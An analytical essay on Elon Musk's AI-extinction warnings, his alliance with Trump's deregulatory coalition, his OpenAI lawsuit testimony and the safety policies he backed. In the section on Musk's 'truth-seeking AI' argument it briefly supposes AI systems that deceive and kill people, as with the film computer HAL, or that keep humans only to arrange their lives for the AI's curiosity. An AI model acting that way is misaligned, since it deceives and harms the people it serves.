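# Elon Musk between AI extinction warnings and Trump-era deregulation

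## Musk, accelerationism and the 2024 Trump coalition

Elon Musk, the head of the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has warned since 2014 that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity. In 2024 he became the largest donor to Donald Trump's presidential campaign. No one else in Trump's coalition was as well known for warning that AI might cause human extinction. The administration he helped elect set out to remove rules on AI, while his own AI company, xAI, raced to build frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time.

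In 2014, Musk told an MIT audience that AI developers were like the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). In 2017, he asked a meeting of American governors for regulation, calling AI a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", unlike car accidents or bad drugs, which harm some people but not society as a whole. He endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, shortly after the assassination attempt in Butler, Pennsylvania, according to The Week's *Elon Musk's alliance with Donald Trump is causing concern across liberal America*. The New York Times' *Elon Musk Spent Over $250 Million to Help Elect Trump* later reported that federal filings showed he had spent that amount on the race in its final months.

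Two weeks after the election, Axios' *Musk is AI policy's giant question mark* (2024) described Musk as having "two very different personas" on AI regulation. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 to protect the world from runaway AI, and had just backed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest models. He was also campaigning against "woke" AI and had built xAI around dropping guardrails against hate speech and misinformation. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for caution, was counting on Musk to bring his safety concerns to Trump's councils.

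Musk's warnings about AI catastrophe could conflict with his opposition to censorship. At the time, under an order from President Biden that Trump was expected to revoke, the Department of Energy was testing whether the AI company Anthropic's models would help a user build a nuclear weapon. Musk warns about this kind of catastrophe, but preventing it means making a model refuse certain requests, which, as Axios pointed out, looks a lot like what he denounces as censorship.

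### Accelerationism, e/acc and plain dislike of rules

In AI policy, accelerationism is the view that companies should develop AI as fast as possible and that rules slowing it do more harm than good. According to *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win* (Goldman, 2025), accelerationists argue that faster progress brings growth and scientific discoveries sooner, and that if superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is coming anyway, the United States should get there before China.

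*Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025) traces the term "accelerationism" from Marxist thought, through the British philosopher Nick Land, to far-right groups that want to hasten the collapse of existing institutions, and treats the Silicon Valley version as related to these. The connection is partly real, since founders of the AI accelerationist movement cite Land. But a reader who assumes the older meaning whenever the term is used in the newer sense will mistake ordinary enthusiasts for revolutionaries.

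Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the online movement that gave the view its name, its slogans and a following in the tech industry. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced it in May 2022, to both applause and bafflement. Beff Jezos was the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google engineer.

In July, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out the theory in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which derives a politics from thermodynamics. They argue that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy, and that futures with more of this are exponentially more probable. In their account, life is one such arrangement, and intelligence is a faster way of finding energy to capture. Firms and states are larger organisms made up of many agents. Markets move resources to whichever of these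 organisms serve civilization, so capitalism is a form of intelligence. The case against regulation rests on Fisher's theorem from biology, which holds that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to its variance in fitness. Regulators reduce variance and steer a chaotic system using crude models, so a regulated society adapts more slowly in the long run than one left alone.

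Even if every step of the physics were correct, it would describe what tends to happen without establishing what anyone should want. A reader commenting on the post made this point with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a patient's cancer because the universe has other uses for her nutrients. The notes also contain a commitment that few voters would share. Beff writes that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and expects minds to leave biology behind to spread to the stars.

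Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought the conclusion to a much larger audience and put it in moral terms. In an October 2023 manifesto, quoted by Fortune (2023), he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that preventing AI that would have saved those lives is a form of murder. E/acc followers call their opponents "doomers", a dismissive word for people who, like Musk, think AI may cause human extinction.

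The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* sorts the right into skeptics, techno-optimists who want AI built and deployed as quickly as possible, and a large middle with roughly the outlook of the Chamber of Commerce. The middle includes the overwhelming majority of elected Republicans, who generally oppose regulation but will bargain over it. Because voters hate data centers, for example, these politicians ask the centers to pay extra for electricity but decline to restrict them. Accelerationists have less room to bargain than the middle does because they see delay itself as the harm.

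Accelerationists and people who oppose AI rules for other reasons usually end up on the same side of a vote, and observers disagree about who belongs in which group. The American Conservative puts Senator Ted Cruz of Texas in the middle. An essay published by UnHerd in the spring of 2025 uses Cruz's remark that he would prefer American killer robots to Chinese ones to sum up the accelerationist case. The same essay counts Meta and Nvidia as accelerationists, though a company that sells AI chips has a reason to oppose limits on AI whatever it believes about the future. Opposition to a particular rule, from Musk or anyone else, is therefore weak evidence of accelerationism.

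### The tech right, the populists and Musk

Two wings of Trump's coalition matter most for AI. The tech right, made up of technology investors and founders who joined him around 2024, was new. Peter Thiel's speech at the 2016 Republican convention caused a stir among his peers, according to Fortune (2024), and both Andreessen and David Sacks backed Hillary Clinton that year. Sacks, an investor and podcast host, became Trump's AI and crypto "czar" and, in Goldman's account, led the accelerationists in Washington. By May 2026 he had moved to the president's council of science advisers, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

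The MAGA populists are the part of Trump's base that distrusts large technology companies and wants AI restrained. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, is a leading voice, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has taken up the cause in Congress. The populists worry about lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, and what Bannon calls "technofeudalism", the control of ordinary Americans by wealthy tech interests. Religious conservatives also object to building "machine gods" at all.

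It is harder to say how much of Trump's base supports the accelerationists. Tim Estes, who founded a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*, that groups out of line with them make up more than 80% of the base. This is one man's estimate, and he has a stake in the issue. Michael Kleinman of the Future of Life Institute, which also wants regulation, made a similar claim to Fortune (2026), saying that Republicans in general want the government to step in once a technology hurts their children or their towns.

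The coalition's two wings clashed publicly from the start. Chronicles' *MAGA's Transhumanist Tension* (2025) called their partnership an "alliance of expedience" and said that Musk and Bannon were criticizing each other by the spring of 2025. New Lines Magazine described the conflict as one between Musk's techno-oligarchs and Bannon's populists.

This account fairly describes who was quarreling with whom, but it is a poor guide to what Musk thinks about AI. He has the tech right's wealth, its dislike of "woke" software and his own AI company, but he doesn't share the belief that unites its accelerationists, that the danger is overblown. Andreessen has dismissed the idea of AI killing humanity as a "category error". Musk puts the chance of it at 10–20%, a figure that led UnHerd to suggest he "might have been one of the more moderating influences" on Trump. E/acc's wish to carry intelligence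 into space might well appeal to Musk, who owns a rocket company, but its indifference to whether humans come along conflicts with his decade of warnings about the danger to humanity.

On extinction, Musk is closer to the populists, some of whom describe superintelligence in terms as dark as his. But he is also the kind of person they oppose, an enormously rich man who is building frontier models and has access to the president. Bannon told Mitchell that the accelerationists had "Elon and David Sacks" on their side. Because Bannon is Musk's enemy, the remark is better evidence of how Bannon divides the two sides than of what Musk believes.

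Musk's position on AI remained hard to classify in September 2026. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of frontier models, and an hour later Musk posted "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. That can be true only of recent years, since in March 2023 he signed the Future of Life Institute's letter requesting a six-month pause in training models stronger than GPT-4. Sacks responded to the September calls by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Seventeen days after Musk's post, xAI and five other companies signed a one-page White House accord on AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms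 as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

### The capture claim

According to the capture claim, accelerationists took control of the American right's AI policy after the 2024 election. Its proponents cite the appointments of Sacks, his adviser Sriram Krishnan (a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz) and Michael Kratsios (who directs the White House science office). They also cite policy. The Civitas Institute lists Vice President JD Vance's dismissal of safety concerns in a speech in Paris, the repeal of Biden-era AI policies, the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. According to Goldman, the accelerationist worldview "almost entirely displaced" the people who had worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. Bannon calls the White House technology office "basically captive". Metcalf makes the broadest claim, that the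 administration as a whole is a vehicle for accelerationism. They differ over Musk. Goldman leaves him out, Bannon lists him among the accelerationists, and Metcalf presents DOGE, the cost-cutting body Musk led in the first months of Trump's second term, as accelerationism in practice.

### Timeline

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Musk tells an MIT audience that AI developers are "summoning the demon" | Pastis |
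| 2015 | Musk co-founds OpenAI as a nonprofit | Axios |
| March 2023 | Musk signs the pause letter | Pastis |
| 12 July 2023 | Musk announces xAI | Pastis |
| 13 July 2024 | Musk endorses Trump | The Week |
| August 2024 | Musk backs SB 1047, which California's governor later vetoes | Axios |
| Mid-2025 | Musk falls out with Trump after DOGE; the two later seem to make up | Chronicles |
| 23 July 2025 | Trump launches the AI Action Plan | Goldman |
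| 11 December 2025 | Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws | Mitchell |
| May 2026 | Trump backs off an executive order on AI after tech billionaires object | Fortune |
| 12 September 2026 | Musk endorses Amodei's call for slower development | Berkowitz |
| 29 September 2026 | xAI signs the White House accord | Basu |

### The kinds of evidence

Musk's statements are the most plentiful evidence about him and the easiest for him to produce. A warning about extinction commits him to nothing and can also serve as an attack on a rival. In October 2024, for example, he said that the most powerful AI should not be in the hands of someone untrustworthy, and named Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. His testimony in his lawsuit against OpenAI deserves more weight because lying under oath carries a penalty, though he still had an interest in winning. He lost the case in May 2026, as covered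 in Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*.

Musk supported SB 1047 even though the AI industry fought it. This was riskier than issuing a warning, because endorsing a bill annoys people he does business with. But such a law would have bound his competitors as well as xAI, so his endorsement is consistent with both concern about AI and commercial self-interest.

The amounts Musk gave to the campaign, much of which went through his own committee, America PAC, are public record, but his motives are not. Semafor's *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?* says Trump "hadn't campaigned on AI", which makes it hard to see Musk's $250 million as payment for an AI policy. Musk's conduct in government is similarly weak evidence of his views on AI, because DOGE's stated job was to cut costs, and a person could do that enthusiastically while holding almost any view about superintelligence.

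Press reports of private lobbying are more relevant because they concern what Musk asked for when he had influence with the president. But they rely heavily on anonymous sources, whose accounts conflict.

xAI's record should be better evidence of Musk's beliefs about AI than a post on X, because it consists of actions that cost money. The record includes the company's system cards, which describe a model's abilities, risks and safety tests at release, and its dealings with CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models. But competition makes the record hard to interpret, because a founder who fears AI may hurry to get there before less careful rivals, and one without that fear will hurry for the money. Axios anticipated this problem in November 2024, when it warned that Musk's position on regulation might become "less a matter of philosophy than of self-interest".

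## What Musk has said about the danger of AI, in public and under oath

Musk first warned about AI by comparing it with other dangers, without putting a number on the risk. In August 2014, two months before the MIT speech about the demon, he tweeted that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes" (quoted in Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk agrees A.I. will hit people ‘like an asteroid’*). In January 2015 he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. He had no AI lab at the time that could benefit from the gift, so it is better evidence that he was worried than any of the speeches.

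Musk says he also warned President Obama. In April 2023 he tweeted that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Obama as president "to encourage AI regulation" instead of promoting his companies. Mollman notes that the two had dinner in San Francisco in February 2015, which fits Musk's claim that they met, but the account of what they discussed is Musk's own. A lawyer later asked him in court whether anyone else had said the meeting was about AI safety.

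On 12 August 2017, while the United States and North Korea were trading threats, Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". Three weeks later, after Vladimir Putin predicted that the leading country in AI would dominate the world, Musk tweeted that competition between nations for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3". Both tweets appear in Pastis. That July, Musk had warned the governors about machines that learn too quickly for anyone to control. The second tweet describes a different danger, since a world war over AI could start while people still controlled the machines.

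Musk later put percentages on the danger. At the Abundance Summit, a technology conference in California, in March 2024, he said he probably agreed with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI had about a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. That October he gave the same range for AI going bad at an investment conference in Riyadh, and in February 2025 he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the chance of annihilation was 20%. The number hardly changed over that year, but the outcome it described did, since AI could "go bad" in many ways that leave most people alive. Because Musk took the figure from Hinton, it is better evidence of whom he agreed with than of any calculation of his own.

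At the same summit, Musk said that the likely good outcome outweighed the bad one, and he did not treat the figure as a reason to stop. Someone with that view can put the risk of extinction at 20% and still want to build the technology quickly, so we cannot infer from the estimate alone which policies Musk would support.

By the summer of 2025, Musk sounded resigned. At the launch of xAI's Grok 4 model that July, he asked whether AI would be bad or good for humanity and said it would most likely be good, as Hetzner (2025) reported in *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*. He added that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it would be bad: "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen." Saying that AI would most likely be good is consistent with his 10–20% estimate, so these remarks don't suggest that he had changed his mind about the odds.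 But his tone had changed since 2017, when he was asking governors to prevent the bad outcome.

### The argument for a truth-seeking AI

Musk gave one of his fullest accounts of how AI might turn out well in a long 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of it in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* and disputes most of what he quotes.

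Musk told Patel that AI might exceed the sum of all human intelligence in five or six years, and that if the trend continued, humans would eventually have less than 1% of the total. He therefore does not think "humans will be in control of something that is vastly more intelligent than humans", and considers it foolish to assume there is any way to keep control.

He is trying to build such an AI anyway because he doesn't think anyone can stop its development. In July 2023, four months after signing the pause letter, he presented xAI in a live audio event on Twitter. He said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but since that did not seem realistic, xAI would try to build it in a good way. He also now sees AI development as a contest with China. According to Mowshowitz's summary of the Patel interview, Musk thinks China wins unless his own plans for robots and data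 centers in space succeed.

This step is hard to defend. Mowshowitz quotes a reply from Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to ban superintelligence. Bensinger objects that people don't have to rely on AI finding them worth keeping, because they can still call for an international ban. He concedes that a ban is not the default outcome, but points out that people can make it more likely by, for example, lobbying their representatives. His objection is stronger against Musk than against almost anyone else, because few people who say that AI can't be stopped have had his money, audience or access to a president.

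If nobody can stop or control AI, people can only influence what it values. Musk proposes building an AI whose purpose is to understand the universe, which is xAI's stated mission, and he thinks good behavior follows from this purpose. An AI that wants to understand the universe has to care about truth, because a deluded mind won't discover new physics or invent technologies that work. It will want to spread intelligence, and probably consciousness, since understanding requires them. It will also be curious about where humanity is going. Musk told Patel that humans are more interesting than rocks, so a curious AI would prefer to keep us around and see how we develop.

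He also believes that making an AI lie is dangerous. His example is the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a spaceship's computer has orders to take the astronauts to a monolith without letting them find out about it, so it plans to kill them and deliver their bodies. Musk concludes that nobody should force an AI to lie. Mowshowitz draws the more usual lesson that even a perfectly honest machine may do what you asked for instead of what you wanted.

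The main objection to Musk's proposal is that an AI's safety depends on its goals, not on how accurate its beliefs are. An AI could know everything about human beings and have no wish to keep them alive. Mowshowitz argues that if all that matters is that some mind understands the universe, that mind need not be human. He also argues that if the AI wants to know where humanity will go, the easiest answer to reach is that humanity has no future. People would have to be more interesting than anything else the AI could make with the same energy, not just more interesting than rocks. Even if the AI kept people because they interested it, he adds, it might arrange their lives to suit its curiosity, which could be very unpleasant for them.

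Musk gave two answers to this sort of worry in the interview. He first said that robots would be less interesting than people because they are all the same. Mowshowitz replies that an AI could get variety by building robots that differ from one another. Musk also said he would tell Grok to care. He imagined reminding it who its "daddy" was and adding, "Don't forget to expand human consciousness." But if Grok spares humanity because its maker told it to, then its pursuit of truth is not what makes it safe, as Musk had originally claimed. He then has the same problem as every other AI developer, which is how to keep a far more intelligent system following an instruction.

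Musk himself gave the example that most undermines his argument. He told Patel that physicists in the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany must have been very truth-seeking, or what they built would not have worked. He mentioned Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer, and said that people stuck in a system they can't escape will do their physics within it. If that is right, a mind can work for a murderous regime no matter how rigorously it seeks the truth.

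Musk also said in the interview that the future would be good as long as it contained intelligence, "ideally" including the human kind, which complicates his image as humanity's defender. But he also called himself "very pro-human" and said he wanted to make sure that people were at least "along for the ride". Mowshowitz concludes that Musk would prefer humans to survive but is "not all that torn up about it". That may be too harsh a reading of an unscripted remark, but by treating human survival as only "ideally" part of a good future, Musk has moved some way toward e/acc.

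A few months later, Musk told a jury that he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans (Reuters, *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*, 2026). By Musk's account, Page said that would be fine so long as AI survived. Musk told him that was insane, and Page called him a "speciesist" for caring about humans more than AI. Musk testified that OpenAI exists because of that insult. His position in the Patel interview was closer to Page's than this testimony suggests, though Musk wants humans to survive and Page, as Musk tells it, didn't mind either way.

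### Safety and profit on the witness stand

The jury heard the Page story because Musk had sued OpenAI, its president, Greg Brockman, and Altman in 2024. He accused them of breaching a charitable trust by taking a nonprofit that he had given money to, and that was meant to benefit humanity, and turning it into a business to enrich themselves. He also sued Microsoft for helping them. He wanted Altman and Brockman removed, the for-profit company dismantled, and well over $100 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. The trial opened in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Musk was the first witness and testified for more than seven hours over three days.

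Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept most of the argument about extinction out of the trial. Musk's lawyers wanted to question Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and the author of a standard AI textbook, about the risk, but she ruled that he could say nothing about a catastrophe or an extinction event, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Musk's lawyer Steven Molo protested that the danger was real, she answered that it was ironic for his client to be developing the same technology. *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes a sharper remark from her, that people "don't want to put the future of humanity into Mr. Musk's hands". The trial therefore produced little about how dangerous AI is, though it did produce sworn testimony about who Musk thinks should be trusted to build it.

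Under friendly questioning, Musk said the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it and to free its builders from the need to create financial returns. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reports that he later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. He did not have to elaborate, because SpaceX had recently bought xAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the law limits what a company may say in that period.

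OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, then asked Musk whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk said it "creates some safety risk". Savitt asked whether xAI suffered from that risk, and Musk said yes, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026).

This admission against his own interest is the most useful thing he said in court. It is hard to imagine him volunteering it on X, where nobody can make him answer a follow-up question. Under pressure, he went from saying that the profit motive would get everyone killed to saying that it creates some risk, and that his own company shares that risk.

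Musk told the jury that he had never objected to for-profit AI companies as such, only to turning a charity into one, which he called "having your cake and eating it too". He accepted outside investment in OpenAI as long as investors' returns were capped and the cap was not so high that it was meaningless. This is a coherent complaint about charity law, but it has little to do with safety, since a model built by a company that was always for-profit is no less dangerous than the same model built by a former charity.

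Ortutay also reports that Savitt asked Musk why he had not founded another nonprofit in the eight years since he left OpenAI. "I thought I had started a nonprofit with OpenAI but they stole ..." Musk replied. The Mendocino Voice's reporter thought this answer was his best moment of the cross-examination. It explains his anger better than it explains why xAI is for-profit, since he could have set up another nonprofit with firmer rules and was rich enough to pay for it. Asked why xAI was not a charity, he said that for-profit companies "can be socially beneficial".

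Musk was less sure of himself on the details of AI safety. When Savitt asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety work, Musk said that a company seeking profit could not be safe. Asked about OpenAI's "safety card", an informal name for a system card, he said, "Why would it be a card?" xAI publishes such documents for its own models. Savitt also confronted him about calling OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* (2026). His answers suggest that he thinks about AI safety mainly in terms of who owns the technology and what they want, and much less in terms of how anyone tests it, though not knowing a piece of jargon proves little about a chief executive who runs several companies.

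### The 2017 negotiations

OpenAI's lawyers did not dispute that AI was dangerous, but argued that Musk had been content with a for-profit OpenAI as long as he expected to control it. They relied on documents that he and his co-founders wrote years before any lawsuit.

PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings in trial* reported that Savitt asked about emails from before OpenAI's 2015 launch in which Musk had discussed whether an ordinary for-profit company would be better. The emails are weak evidence of anything, because founders usually consider several structures before they choose one. Musk testified that he could have started OpenAI as a for-profit and "specifically chose not to".

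The events of 2017 are harder for him to explain. The founders had realized they would need billions of dollars for computing power, which donations were unlikely to supply. According to a timeline OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, everyone including Musk agreed that summer that a for-profit was the next step. Musk then demanded a majority of the equity, absolute control and the role of chief executive, and in September he registered a new company for the purpose.

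OpenAI, a defendant in the case, chose what to put in that timeline, but Musk's own words support the central point. Engadget's *OpenAI published more of Elon Musk’s emails* quotes him as writing that he "would unequivocally have initial control of the company". Under the plan, he would have named four members of a twelve-seat board, while Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, would have had one seat each. His majority of those seven seats would have put him in charge until other people filled the remaining five.

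Musk told jurors that he had meant his majority stake to shrink quickly as investors came in. Altman agreed that Musk had said at the time he wanted control only in the early days, but testified that Musk would not sign a contract to that effect. In Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman recalls that when the co-founders asked what would happen to that control if Musk died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children".

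That story depends on Altman's word, and Musk's lawyers spent much of their time attacking his credibility. They cited former colleagues who had questioned his honesty, among them Sutskever and the former chief technology officer Mira Murati. The written record from 2017 is therefore stronger evidence. That September, Brockman and Sutskever, two of OpenAI's founders, sent Musk an email, part of which appears in Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. The founders had started OpenAI partly to keep any one person from controlling AI, and the email warned that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever a human mind can). Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown them that absolute control was "extremely important" to him.

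Musk's reply began "Guys, I've had enough." He told them to either do something on their own or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and said he would stop funding them until they firmly committed to staying. Altman wrote back the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit. The Ringer (2026) reprints the exchange, which jurors also saw.

Musk's 2017 email insisting that OpenAI remain a charity is good evidence for him when read alone, but he wrote it in answer to a message that objected to his having control, after months of negotiating over a for-profit that he would have run. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* also says that his liaison to the company told the others a few weeks later that the commitment he wanted included two more board seats for himself. Musk's explanation was that his partners had gone back on what they had agreed and really wanted a for-profit in which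 they held as many shares as possible. Even if he was right about them, he was prepared to give up the nonprofit form on terms that suited him.

His later behavior also undercuts his testimony that the absence of a profit motive is what makes AI safe. He left OpenAI's board in 2018 and founded xAI as a for-profit in 2023. In February 2025 he and a group of for-profit investors offered about $97 billion for control of OpenAI. None of this shows that he was insincere about the danger, since fear of AI could also have made him want to be in charge.

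Some documents also supported Musk. In late 2022 he texted Altman that Microsoft's planned $10 billion investment was a "bait and switch", and Altman replied, "I agree this feels bad." Altman then offered him a chance to buy stock, which Musk told the jury "felt like a bribe". The texts show that Musk was complaining about OpenAI's direction months before he launched a competitor, which counts against OpenAI's suggestion that he sued only to hurt a rival. However, they did not help him on the issue that decided the case.

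### The verdict

On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The jury was advisory, so the decision belonged to the judge, who immediately adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk had three years to sue from when he knew about the conduct he was complaining of. The jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). He did not file until 2024.

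Musk had made this harder to contest with a Twitter post in September 2020. After OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive license to its GPT-3 language model, he wrote that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Microsoft's lawyer got him to agree that he was a literal person who said what he meant, then showed him the post. Musk answered that he had meant it at the time, but that Altman had later reassured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission.

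Because the case ended on timing, the jury never decided whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charitable trust, or whether Musk's donations of about $38 million had created one. It did not need to decide the claim against Microsoft. It also did not rule on OpenAI's "unclean hands" defense, which held that Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Savitt said afterwards that the verdict confirmed the lawsuit was "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but the jury made no such finding. The verdict therefore neither proves that Musk's fears are a pose nor clears OpenAI of wrongdoing.

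Musk called the outcome of his suit against OpenAI a "calendar technicality" in a post on X and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. He said Altman and Brockman had undoubtedly enriched themselves by "stealing a charity", and the only question was when. The judge indicated that an appeal would be difficult, because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn a jury's factual findings. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

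## The AI policies Musk has publicly backed

Between March 2023 and September 2026, Musk publicly backed five proposals for restraining AI developers: a six-month pause, a federal "referee", a California safety law, a system in which rival labs check each other's models, and finally a slower pace across the industry. The California bill would have constrained him the most, because it would have put legal duties on his own company. By 2026 he had switched from wanting the state to check AI developers to wanting their competitors to do it.

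### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked every AI lab to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

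Nobody knew how to meet that standard, and six months was a short time to find out. The signatories also asked governments for longer-term measures, including new regulatory agencies for AI, tracking of large stocks of computing power, and legal liability for harm that AI causes. They wrote that decisions such as whether to risk losing control of civilization "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

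The pause would have applied to very few companies. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute stressed that it was not asking for a halt to AI research in general or to the use of systems already on the market. OpenAI was the obvious target. xAI, which Musk had incorporated earlier that month, had no model to stop training. A pause would not have held xAI back, and it would have given Musk six months to hire researchers and buy chips while the leading companies paused training. His signature is therefore weak evidence of his motives. He had been warning about AI for almost nine years and may well have signed out of fear, but a late entrant without that fear would also have had a competitive reason to sign.

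When Fortune (2023) reported on the letter, more than 1,100 people had signed it, including the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. The number of signatories later passed 31,000. None of the leading labs paused, and no government ordered them to. By July, Musk was calling a pause unrealistic.

### The Senate forum

On 13 September 2023, Musk joined more than 20 other technology and civil society leaders at a closed Senate forum on AI. *Elon Musk tells senators AI is a double-edged sword* (Edgerton, 2023) relies on a person in the room for its account of his remarks. Musk told the senators that AI could do tremendous good but could also put civilization at risk. He described data centers big enough to be visible from space, with a level of intelligence that is hard to comprehend. He also said he had raised the dangers of superintelligence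 with senior officials in China.

Musk advised the senators not to worry about self-driving cars and to focus on what he called "deeper AI". This fits his view of where the danger lies, since a faulty car can kill only a small number of people. The advice would also have directed new rules away from Tesla, which sells driver-assistance software.

In this account, Musk describes a danger without asking for any particular law. He was more specific outside the forum, where he told reporters that AI needed a "referee", by which he meant a federal regulator. Such a regulator would presumably have had power over xAI too, but Musk risked very little by calling for one because there was no bill before him with a threshold or a penalty. Congress did not create the regulator, so the forum is mainly useful as a record of what Musk wanted in 2023.

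### SB 1047

SB 1047 was the first of these proposals to near a vote in the legislature. San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener wrote it to regulate developers of the largest models. According to Quartz, it would have required them to adopt safeguards, run safety tests and build in a kill switch that could shut a model down at any time. The state attorney general could have taken action against a developer whose model caused "severe harm".

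Musk announced his support for California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly passed it and six weeks after he endorsed Trump. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote, but California "should probably pass" it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) quotes the post at length. In it, Musk argued that AI should be regulated like any other product that might endanger the public. He said he had advocated this for over 20 years, though his known public warnings go back only about half that far.

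He was right that it would upset people. OpenAI had opposed the bill the week before, arguing that such rules belonged at the federal level, according to Fortune (2024). Several prominent California Democrats also opposed it, including former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) summarizes the other companies' arguments. Google DeepMind said that the bill would burden developers and that state oversight would fragment regulation. Meta objected to the risk assessments required before deploying a model. Anthropic initially had concerns about key provisions and helped reshape the bill. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then concluded that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

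Fortune (2024) reported that Marc Andreessen also opposed the bill. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, had invested in xAI that May, so Musk was publicly backing a bill that one of his investors opposed.

The bill would almost certainly have covered xAI. Under the final text, a newly trained model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million, although Quartz describes the two thresholds as alternatives. A model that crossed the computing threshold would usually have crossed the cost threshold as well. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second when training a model. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour.

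xAI's newest model in August 2024, Grok 2, was probably too small to count. Its successors were not. SB 53, a narrower law that California adopted a year later, has the same computing threshold, and Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, compare it with estimates of the computation that went into well-known models. Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, and Grok 4, which followed that July, are both above it. The United States Studies Centre, which published their work, counted only three models that met SB 53's criteria, from developers such as OpenAI and xAI. If the governor had signed SB 1047, Musk's company would have been one of the first with duties under it. Nor could he have escaped by moving. He had pledged to leave California, but *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) pointed out that xAI would be subject to the bill anyway.

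Musk may also have liked putting these duties on OpenAI. But the fixed costs of complying with a safety law usually weigh more on a company that is trying to catch up, as xAI was, than on the leader. OpenAI fought the bill even though it stood to gain more from burdening its competitors. The endorsement is therefore the best evidence among the five that Musk wanted the government to restrain AI developers, including himself, though it was a single post, hedged with the word "probably".
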